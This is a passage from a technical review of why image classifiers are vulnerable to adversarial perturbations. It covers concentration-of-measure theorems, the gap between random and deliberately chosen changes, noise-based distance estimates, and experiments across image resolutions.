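*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the error-region definition and shows that the argument requires only concentration of measure, not a sphere. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than a distance b from a set holding at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

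If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half lie farther away, and call these the safe inputs. By the definition of α, the points within b₁ of a safe input have total probability at least 1 − α(b₁), so the remaining points have probability at most α(b₁). The error rate is greater than that, so at least one error lies within b₁ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of a safe input.

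The inputs within b₁ of an error account for more than half of the probability, so by the definition of α, all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

On the unit sphere, α(b) is at most 0.63·exp(−(d − 1)b²/2), with distance measured along the surface. For d = 500 and an error rate of 0.1%, b₁ is 0.16. Reaching 99% of inputs takes a further 0.13, so 99% of the sphere is within 0.29 of an error.

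Many other spaces behave the same way, including the uniform distribution on a cube and the Gaussian distribution. The required change shrinks as 1/√d relative to the size of the space. The theorem also covers any distribution with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates changed. With 150,528 independent coordinates and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 1,178 coordinates (0.8%) is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. A lower error rate continues to protect against small changes as d grows only if it shrinks exponentially with d.

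The same argument applies to an attacker who wants one particular wrong category, with the region assigned to that category replacing the set of errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the extra distance needed to reach that category, rather than just any error, becomes negligible as d grows, under mild conditions on the number of categories and the volume of their regions.

Photographs do not have independent coordinates, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether they form a concentrated space. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers made a flat cut across one of the directions of greatest variation and treated the region beyond it as the errors. This region held 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 from the average digit. An ordinary convolutional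 network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A theorem based only on the error rate therefore cannot explain why the network's errors on MNIST are so close. Other researchers have since estimated the concentration of real data sets to learn how stable a classifier could be, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reviews several of their methods.

### Images from a smooth generator

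*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes an assumption about how images arise instead of one about pixels. It assumes that a generator g turns a list z of k random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image. Many image-generating networks work this way. It also assumes that g is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, where L is a constant. Since z can be much shorter than the list of pixels, k is closer to an intrinsic dimension than to d.

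The lists z are concentrated, and the smoothness of g carries this over to the images. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition. If no category contains more than half of the images, the share of images that are within a distance η of another generated image with a different prediction is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 0.83. We can judge whether 2L is small by scaling the images so that their average length equals that of z, which is at least √(k − 1). With L = 1 and k = 10,000, a change of 2% of the average length is then enough for 83% of images. With k = 100, the change is 20% of the average length, which is not small. The theorem therefore depends on images having many independent sources of variation.

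The share rises with the number of categories. For changes of size L, the general formula gives 68% with two equally common categories, 89% with ten and 98% with a thousand. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on a share δ of images, the probability that a single change alters both predictions is at least the bound above minus 2δ. This could explain the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

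Because the theorem covers any classifier, it covers people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is stable under small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many latent numbers. If such a generator made both dogs and cats, it would have to pass through pictures that are neither, and the theorem implies that most of its pictures would lie close to such a transition. Real photographs of animals rarely look close to one, which is an intuitive reason to doubt that they come from such a generator.

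### Images in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with the d-dimensional cube of possible images, which has volume 1. Their main assumption is that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U. The lowest possible U is 1, which requires the class to be spread evenly over the whole cube.

Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

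1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either gets a random member of the class wrong already or can be made to do so by a change of ℓ2 length at most ε. Here "wrong" means different from the original class, which is the corrupted-instance definition. The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives π.

The proof resembles the one for the sphere. The part of the cube outside the class's region has at least half the volume. The points within ε of that part fill all but exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Only points in the remainder are safe, so if the class's density is at most U, the fraction of its members that are safe is at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

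For U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so the probability is at least 0.993. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it matters because distances within the cube grow with dimension while ε stays the same. The squared difference between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate, so the points are about √(d/6) apart. At d = 3,072 that distance is 22.6, and a change of length 1 is 4.4% of it. At d = 150,528 the distance is 158, and the change is 0.6% of it.

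A change of length 1 may still be easy to see. A classifier that checks only whether the first pixel is brighter than 1/2 satisfies the theorem, but fooling it can require changing that pixel by up to half of its full range. This classifier also shows why the theorem is weak for ℓ∞ limits. With a limit of 8/255 per coordinate, an attacker could flip the answer for only about 6% of evenly spread inputs. Shafahi and colleagues observe that, because classes can be split this way, an ℓ∞ theorem on the cube could not be much stronger.

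The theorem requires a class to occupy at most half of the cube, which excludes classifiers that are stable only because they give the same answer everywhere. If a classifier answered "don't know" for most of the cube, the theorem would no longer guarantee wrong answers, but an attacker could still alter images so that the classifier answers "don't know".

Shafahi and colleagues do not conclude that high dimension is the main cause of instability, because U can grow with d. They consider enlarging the MNIST images by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of copies. They prove that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε. The enlarged images are also b times as long, so the limit on stability is the same relative to the length of the images. This agrees with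 the pixel-copying experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two data sets of nearly equal dimension, MNIST enlarged to 56×56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone does not determine vulnerability. They attribute the difference at least in part to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to a lower U. However, the comparison cannot separate limits imposed by the data from weaknesses in the classifiers.

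### Classes that fill almost no volume

The assumption about U is very restrictive. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a box inside the cube, with sides of 0.998 instead of 1. At d = 3,072 the volume of the box is 0.998^3,072, or 0.0021, so U is 469. For ε = 1 the formula then gives a lower bound of 1 − 469 × 0.0069 = −2.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be negative.

In general, if nearly all of a class lies in a region of volume e^(−ad), then U must be at least about e^(ad). Let γ be the average squared change per coordinate, so that ε² = γd. The guaranteed probability is then at most about

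1 − exp(−d(πγ − a)) / (2π√(γd)).

When a is greater than πγ, the subtracted term grows exponentially with d and the guarantee disappears. For a change of 8/255 in every coordinate, πγ is 0.0031. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who worked out this form of the bound, estimated that a is far larger than this for real image classes. They call such classes localised.

A vacuous bound does not prove that a stable classifier exists, because stability also requires the classes to be separated. If all the classes shared the smaller box, we could apply the theorem to that box and recover almost the same guarantee as before.

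Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned these two requirements into theorems. They first proved that a stable classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Let A be the region that a classifier assigns to some category, and let S be the points of A that no change of length ε can move out of A. A ball of radius ε around any point of S then fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a minimum volume for a set thickened in this way, implies that

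volume of S ≤ (1 − ε)^d × volume of A.

At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the volume of S is less than 10^-140 times that of A. If the classifier is stable on most members of the class, those members must all be in S. So if people recognise photographs stably, at least some classes of photographs must be localised. Pal and colleagues take human vision as a sign that some are.

The converse also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region and at most τ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier can then label all points within ε of a class's region as that class, after resolving any overlaps. Under changes of length up to ε, it is wrong on at most a share δ + τ of inputs.

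Pal and colleagues give the example of a unit sphere with a fixed point P on it. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of P, and its density rises without limit towards P, so U is infinite and the earlier theorems guarantee nothing. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. They separate the classes with a flat cut at distance 0.1 from P, but a cut 45 degrees from P is far more stable. At d = 500, no change of length 0.6 along the surface can carry a member of the first class across that second cut, and such a change can carry only about two in 100,000 members of the other class across it. Concentration of measure makes the classifier more stable in this case, because it places almost all of the other class near the equator at right angles to P.

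Pal and colleagues also criticise arguments that begin with a classifier's errors. People sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, but small changes do not make them misread most other digits. This observation about human vision does not come from a controlled test. It is consistent with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, but if it is right, natural images do not form the kind of concentrated space the theorem requires.

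Training may still fail to find a stable classifier. The proof shows that one exists but gives no general way to construct it from training data, and other theorems show that finding one can be computationally hard. Pal and colleagues constructed a classifier with proven guarantees for the special case where each class lies near a low-dimensional linear subspace, and tested it on MNIST.

### Can an attacker find the errors?

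The impossibility theorems also show only that an adversarial example exists near an image, and an attacker may not be able to find it. For instance, Shafahi and colleagues mention that a classifier's score might be flat around an image, which would give a gradient search no slope to follow. However, the search is provably feasible in some spaces. For inputs with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks whose running time grows only as a power of d, provided that the error rate is not negligible.

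*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the existence of small adversarial changes from the search for them within one theory. The data lie on a surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the input space, and attacks may leave that surface. For each data point x, φ(x) is the size of the smallest change that takes x to the decision boundary. The points with φ(x) ≤ δ form the escape set at budget δ, and the probability of this set is the share of the data that is vulnerable. The search part concerns whether a particular attack can reach the boundary using local information such as gradients.

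This setting suits photographs better than a uniform distribution over a cube does. But Huang describes the theory as structural and leaves the statistical details to each application. The theory can be used to state precisely how vulnerable a classifier is on a given distribution, but not to determine whether most photographs must lie close to a decision boundary.

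## Why do random changes do so little harm?

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood heavy random noise far better than much smaller changes chosen to cause errors. Much of this difference arises because, in a high-dimensional space, almost all of a random change runs parallel to the decision boundary and so brings the input no closer to another category.

### The √d gap

If an input lies at a distance r from a flat decision boundary, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length r and is perpendicular to it. A random change of length ρ has one part perpendicular to the boundary and one part parallel to it. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the perpendicular part typically has a size of only ρ/√d. On average, the parallel part accounts for all but a fraction 1/d of the squared length.

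ρ has to be about r√d for the perpendicular part to be about as long as r. Even then, half of all random changes point away from the boundary. The factor √d is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a 32×32 colour image and 388 for a 224×224 colour image.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a theorem for linear classifiers. They compared the length of the shortest change that flips the answer with the greatest length at which random changes flip it no more than a share ε of the time, averaging both over the inputs. For ε below 1/12, the ratio of the second length to the first lies between

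√d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε).

At ε = 1%, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. When d is large, the perpendicular part of a random change is close to normally distributed, so the ratio is about 0.43√d.

They also measured both lengths for support vector machines, which leave a wide gap between the boundary and the training examples. The two tasks were telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. All images had length 1.

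| Task | Boundary | Chosen change | Random change (1% flip) | Ratio | 0.43√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s and 5s | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| 4s and 5s | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| 4s and 5s | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

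The agreement is close, though the CIFAR-10 ratios are uncertain by up to about a fifth because the shortest lengths were rounded. The quadratic and cubic classifiers show nearly the same gap as the linear ones, even though the √d theorem does not cover them.

The theorem for quadratic classifiers covers only changes chosen to fool the classifier. It sets an upper limit on the average distance to the boundary, which depends on how much the classes differ in the average products of pairs of coordinates. For linear classifiers, the limit depends on the distance between the average images of the classes, which is often much smaller. In one example, the classifier must distinguish images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal line, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can be perfectly accurate by adding up the brightness, but a tiny change in brightness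 fools it. For 2×2 images, a quadratic classifier that compares products of pixels detects the direction of the line instead. Its boundary is 0.71 away, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier when the brightness difference is small.

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are unstable because they are not flexible enough for their task. The digit results fit this, but on aeroplanes and cars the more flexible classifiers were hardly more stable than the linear one.

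### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Its component perpendicular to a flat boundary is also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. It therefore carries the input across a boundary at distance r with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the same normal probability as in the bound for the sphere. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation in reverse. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is at distance

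r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For μ = 1%, the boundary is 2.33σ away. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which is 388σ at d = 150,528, or about 167 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector would be only 1.73σ long, too short to reach the boundary.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary | Noise length ÷ distance, d = 3,072 | Noise length ÷ distance, d = 150,528 |
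|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 12 | 82 |

Even if a classifier fails on only one in a million noisy copies of an input, its decision boundary can be 82 times closer to that input than a typical noisy copy is.

To test whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues used several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained with noise and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with repeated gradient steps. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no closer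 than the networks' errors in noise would lead one to expect, so there is no need to assume a strangely shaped boundary.

However, the prediction can be far off for a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the predicted distance to an error was 0.246. A search for a "miniature poodle" error found one at distance 0.189, but a search for an error of any category found one at 0.024.

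Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary gives the largest median distance to an error, and the five networks they tested came close to this limit. Unlike the theorems about photographs, this one needs no doubtful assumption about the data, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly. But it limits the distance from the noisy copies, and the original image may be closer to an error or farther away.

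### When the boundary curves

The parallel part of a random change is harmless only if the boundary stays flat over its whole length. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R, and the input is just inside it, at distance r from the surface. Moving the input a distance s parallel to the nearest part of the boundary brings it closer to the boundary by about s²/(2R). Over the distance r√d, that comes to dr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much greater than dr/2. For a large photograph, R would have to be much more than 75,000 times r. If R is only 100 times r, a random change of length about 14r is enough to cross the boundary in any high dimension.

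The opposite curvature makes the gap larger. If the errors lie inside a small ball near the input, almost every random change misses it. A classifier can then make almost no errors under random noise and still have an adversarial example at distance r, so an estimate based on noise would be too optimistic.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d gap still holds, up to constant factors, if the boundary bends gently enough. For each side of each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on that side. They measure bending by the smallest radius among these balls. For purely random changes, their condition requires this radius to be at least 5dr, or about 750,000 times r for a large photograph. This is often stricter than necessary, because it limits the sharpest bend in any direction, while a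 random change is mostly affected by the average bend over all directions. They report that their estimates closely match the behaviour of trained deep networks, and take this as evidence that the networks' boundaries curve little.

Their theorem also covers an attacker who can choose the best change only within a random m-dimensional subspace. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful change has a length of about r√(d/m), which is 10r when m is 1% of d. Changes can therefore be mostly random in direction and still be much more dangerous than pure noise.

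### Accurate, apparently stable and vulnerable

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a model in which a classifier is accurate and withstands random noise, yet is vulnerable to adversarial attacks on almost every input. Each of the two classes lies in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance h from it, and the classifier assigns a point to a class according to which side it is on. The balls overlap heavily when h is small. The density of each class is at most A times the uniform density on its ball.

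When A is moderate and d is large, almost all of each class lies close to the equator of its ball that is parallel to the cut, so almost every input is on the correct side, about h from the cut. The table gives the three properties and the bounds Sutton and colleagues proved, with values for h = 0.05, A = 1 and d = 150,528.

| Property | Meaning | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The classifier labels unchanged inputs correctly | Error rate at most ½A(1 − h²)^(d/2) | Less than 10^-80 |
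| Apparent stability | Random changes of length up to ρ rarely cause an error | Probability at most A(1 − (h/(1 + ρ))²)^(d/2) | 2 in 10 million for ρ = 2.5 |
| Vulnerability | Some change of length at most t causes an error | Share of inputs at least 1 − ½A(1 − (t − h)²)^(d/2) | 99.97% for t = 0.06 |

In this example, a random change almost never causes the classifier to make a mistake, even when it is about 40 times as long as a deliberately chosen change that does. The attack is also easy to find, because the gradient points straight across the decision boundary. Most attacks that push one input well past the boundary also work on other members of the same class.

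Localised classes break the limit on density, but the contrast between random and chosen changes does not depend on it. For any single input at distance r from a flat boundary, a random change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2).

This probability falls exponentially with d only if ρ/r stays fixed. If the noise in each pixel stays the same, ρ grows as √d and the failure rate may not fall, as the formula of Ford and colleagues also implies.

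Sutton and colleagues extended their theorems to arbitrary data and to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane. If L is the steepest slope of the boundary relative to the plane, moving a distance ρ parallel to the plane can bring the boundary closer by up to Lρ. The exponential protection therefore covers only noise of length up to roughly r/L, where r is the distance to the boundary. With a slope of 0.1, that limit is about ten times r, however large d is. For slopes above 1, their bound does not show that random changes are less harmful than chosen ones.

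### How a margin hides the instability

The vulnerability is hard to detect with random changes only because typical inputs lie some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which they cut a uniformly filled ball in half and moved the halves apart by 2h. Each half is a class, and the classifier separates them perfectly.

When h is zero, the halves touch. A typical input is then about 1/√d from the cut, and a random change of length ρ moves it by about ρ/√d perpendicular to the cut. Both distances shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the chance of an error approaches a constant. That constant is about 3% for ρ = 0.1 and 25% for ρ = 1, so a tester would soon see errors.

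If the margin h is fixed above zero, an input must move at least that far toward the boundary to cause an error. The part of a random change in that direction shrinks as the dimension grows, so the chance of an error falls exponentially. The margin protects inputs against every change shorter than h. Slightly longer changes can still cause errors if they are chosen deliberately, but the margin makes this hard to detect by testing with random noise of similar length.

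### Experiments on images

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four image datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), a German traffic-sign dataset and ImageNet. For the first three, they trained a convolutional network on each pair of classes they studied. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs.

For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 step sizes in that direction, up to an ℓ2 length of 5. They recorded the shortest step that changed the model's answer, if any did. They then applied 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times that length. An image counted as a failure if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer. The table gives their results on test images, using the median where there were several pairs of classes.

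| Images | Accuracy | Fooled by a chosen change | Fooled by any of 2,000 random changes: 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, 28×28 grey | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs, 30×30 colour | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, 224×224 colour | 70.8% | 94.2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2.5% |
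| ImageNet, VGG19, 224×224 colour | 66.5% | 97.1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.4% |

The percentages for random changes are out of the images that a deliberately chosen change could fool. A single random change alters the answer much less often. For one picture of an aeroplane, only 4 of the 2,000 longest random changes did so. The low rates on ImageNet match the theory's prediction for larger images, although the networks and the number of categories also differ.

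Random changes ten times as long as the chosen change alter the model's answer far too often for a flat boundary at the recorded distance. At d = 3,072, the formula for a single input gives each draw at most a one in ten million chance of altering the answer, so 2,000 draws should do so for no more than 0.02% of images, but they did for about 41%. For one picture of a cat, the chosen change had length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 also altered the answer. If the boundary were flat, that failure rate would imply a distance of about 0.6. The search along a single gradient direction may have missed a much shorter change, or the boundary may curve towards the image. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

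### Testing and training with noise

Testing a model with random changes the same size as an adversarial attack is almost useless. If a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from a 32×32 colour image, a tester would need more than 10²⁷ random changes of length 5r to expect a single error. Sutton and colleagues extend this criticism to defences that rely on noise, although randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the image instead of looking for an error.

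If the noise is made much stronger, so that 1% of noisy copies fail, the formula of Ford and colleagues gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary from a few thousand samples. But this noise is many times as long as that distance, so the estimate is reliable only if the boundary is nearly flat over a region much larger than the one of interest.

Training with noise has the same problem of scale. Noise of ℓ2 length 1 on a 32×32 colour image has a standard deviation of only 0.018 per coordinate, so the error rate is near 1% even when a flat boundary is just 0.04 away. Pushing the boundary to a distance of 1 at the same error rate takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.43 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, which obscures much of the picture.

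Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise drawn uniformly between −a and a for each coordinate. On birds versus cats, test accuracy fell from 85.2% without noise to 76.4% at a = 1, while the share of images for which a chosen change could fool the network rose slightly, from 90.0% to 92.4%. However, the average length of those changes rose from 0.37 to 1.05. Sutton and colleagues suggest that part of this increase may come from selection, because a less accurate network misclassifies images near the boundary first, and the attack test leaves out misclassified images. Noise of about the same length drawn from a ball gave similar results.

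Ford and colleagues found more benefit from training with noise when they measured the distance to the nearest error than when they counted the images an attack could fool. Both training with noise and adversarial training moved errors farther away on average. Adversarial training increased this distance more, though it improved performance in noise less than training with noise did.

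## What do measurements on real image classifiers show?

The cube theorem applies to photographs only if each class spreads over enough of the cube, and the theorems about random weights do not show how trained networks respond when images have more pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured both the spread of each class and the response of trained networks on the same collections of images.

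### The same pictures at several resolutions

They began with three collections of large images. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 computer-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject matter stays the same. The larger versions contain detail that the smaller ones lack, unlike those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who enlarged small pictures by copying pixels and so added no new information.

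At each resolution they trained four kinds of network. Three are convolutional designs (MobileNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNet) pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth is a small classifier that takes as its input the output of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Each kind came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that clean the image before classifying it, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. Across three collections and four resolutions, they trained 192 networks in total.

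### How little of the cube an image class fills

To find out how tightly a class is packed, they rotated the coordinate axes to line up with the class's principal components and drew the smallest box along those axes that holds every image. If the box has volume V, their measure of localisation is

λ = −ln(V)/d.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ), or 0.45 for λ = 0.80. The box has volume e^(−λd), so λ takes the place of a in the earlier bound for localised classes.

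The box has zero volume unless there are more images than coordinates. So, for this measurement only, they used images of 32 to 96 pixels a side and made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

| Images | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole collection, 32×32 | Whole collection, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
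| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For classes this localised, the cube theorem gives no guarantee unless πγ is close to or above λ, where γ is the mean squared change per coordinate. For λ = 0.80, γ must be about 0.25, which is enough to erase the picture by painting it all mid-grey, since that changes each coordinate by at most 0.5. For λ = 2.91, γ must be about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1 reached by swapping pure black and pure white everywhere. The changes that fooled the trained networks had mean squared errors of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, and some were smaller. At γ = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.80, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is about −10^1066 for a 32×32 image.

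Part of the rise in λ with resolution is probably an artefact. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 coordinates, nearly as many as the 30,000 images in each VegSeed class, and with so few images a principal component analysis underestimates the spread along the narrowest axes. For independent Gaussian data, random-matrix theory gives a resulting error in λ of about 0.4 for 96×96 images and 0.03 for 32×32 images. Altered copies of one photograph are not independent, so the real error may be larger. Correcting it would still not make the theorem's guarantee useful, because at γ = 10⁻⁴ the guarantee is vacuous in high dimensions for any λ much above 0.0003.

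A large λ is also weak evidence about whether a stable classifier exists. Enlarging pictures by copying pixels makes the box completely flat and λ infinite, but it doesn't change the best achievable stability per pixel. Pal and colleagues showed that stability also requires the classes to be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition generally intractable to check for real images, so they attacked the networks instead.

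### How large a change it takes

Their attack took repeated gradient steps and stopped as soon as the network's classification changed. They tuned the step size for each network to keep the change to the image small, then recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The search may miss smaller changes that would also work, so these figures are upper limits on the error needed.

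The table gives some of the results in millionths, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the mean squared error converted to an ℓ2 length, √(γd). The "most stable" rows show the best of the 16 networks at each resolution.

| Images and network | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | ℓ2 length, 64×64 → 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP | 1.74 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
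| VegSeed, most stable | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30, MobileNet | 12.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.39 → 0.46 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.41 → 0.91 |
| Food-30, most stable | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet50 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, most stable | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 0.93 → 1.2 |

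The error per pixel required to create an adversarial example was lower at 400×400 than at 64×64 for all 32 networks trained on Food-30 and ResynthDB at both resolutions, with or without a defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude from this that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases.

### Easier in what sense?

For CLIP on VegSeed, the mean squared error fell tenfold from the small images to the large ones, which means the typical change per pixel fell from a third of a brightness step to a tenth. But the large images have 39 times as many coordinates, so the total (ℓ2) length of the change nearly doubled. The large images are therefore easier to attack under a fixed limit on the change per pixel, but harder under a fixed limit on its ℓ2 length.

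Two reference points help to interpret such numbers. First, a classifier for large images can always average each block of pixels and then apply a network for small images. Fooling this classifier takes exactly the same mean squared error as fooling the small network, so stability per pixel need not fall as images get larger, although shrinking the picture may reduce accuracy. Second, the theorems about random weights suggest that the ℓ2 distance to the boundary stays constant as d grows, when the input coordinates are of order 1. The mean squared error would then fall in proportion to 1/d, or 39-fold from 64×64 to 400×400.

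On Food-30, the fall was between 5-fold and 28-fold for all 16 combinations of network and defence. These networks lost much of the per-pixel stability that averaging would have preserved, but the total length of the change grew. On ResynthDB, the fall ranged from 6-fold to 342-fold. In seven of the eight versions of MobileNet and ResNet50, the total length also shrank, so the larger images were easier to attack whether the change was measured per pixel or by total length. In the eighth version, the total length stayed the same.

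ResynthDB is also the collection in which the categories differ least visibly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect of dimension may be stronger when a classifier relies on weak cues. If the traces that distinguish image generators are faint, fine patterns, shrinking the picture would remove many of them, and a network for large pictures could learn cues that an attacker can overwrite with tiny changes. For ResNet50 at 400×400, the typical change was 0.06 of a brightness step. If that change were spread evenly, rounding would remove it when the picture was saved in an ordinary image file.

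Their results on targeted attacks, which force one particular wrong category, also depend on the choice of units. On VegSeed, averaged over target categories, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. On ResynthDB, the ratio was 3.5 at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest. The absolute gap in mean squared error narrowed on all three collections, as their theory for the cube predicts, but the gap in ℓ2 length on Food-30 grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

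### What else changes with resolution

Several features of the experiment besides the number of pixels change with resolution or interact with it:

- The convolutional networks had learned their filters from ImageNet photographs, usually about 224 pixels wide. A 64×64 picture and a 400×400 picture both present objects at a different scale from that, and fine-tuning may not adapt the filters equally well to each.
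- CLIP resizes every picture to 224×224. Its network always receives 150,528 numbers, so in its rows the resolution sets how many numbers the attacker controls and how much detail the picture holds, but not the input dimension of the network.
- The design of the most stable network varies. On VegSeed, it is EfficientNet at 64×64 and ResNet50 at the other sizes, so the largest drop in that row, from 667 to 100, partly reflects a change of design.
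- Adversarial training may have protected large images less. The training attacks took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual, no training attack was longer than 2 at any resolution, and a length of 2 allows about a sixth of the change per pixel at 400×400 that it allows at 64×64.

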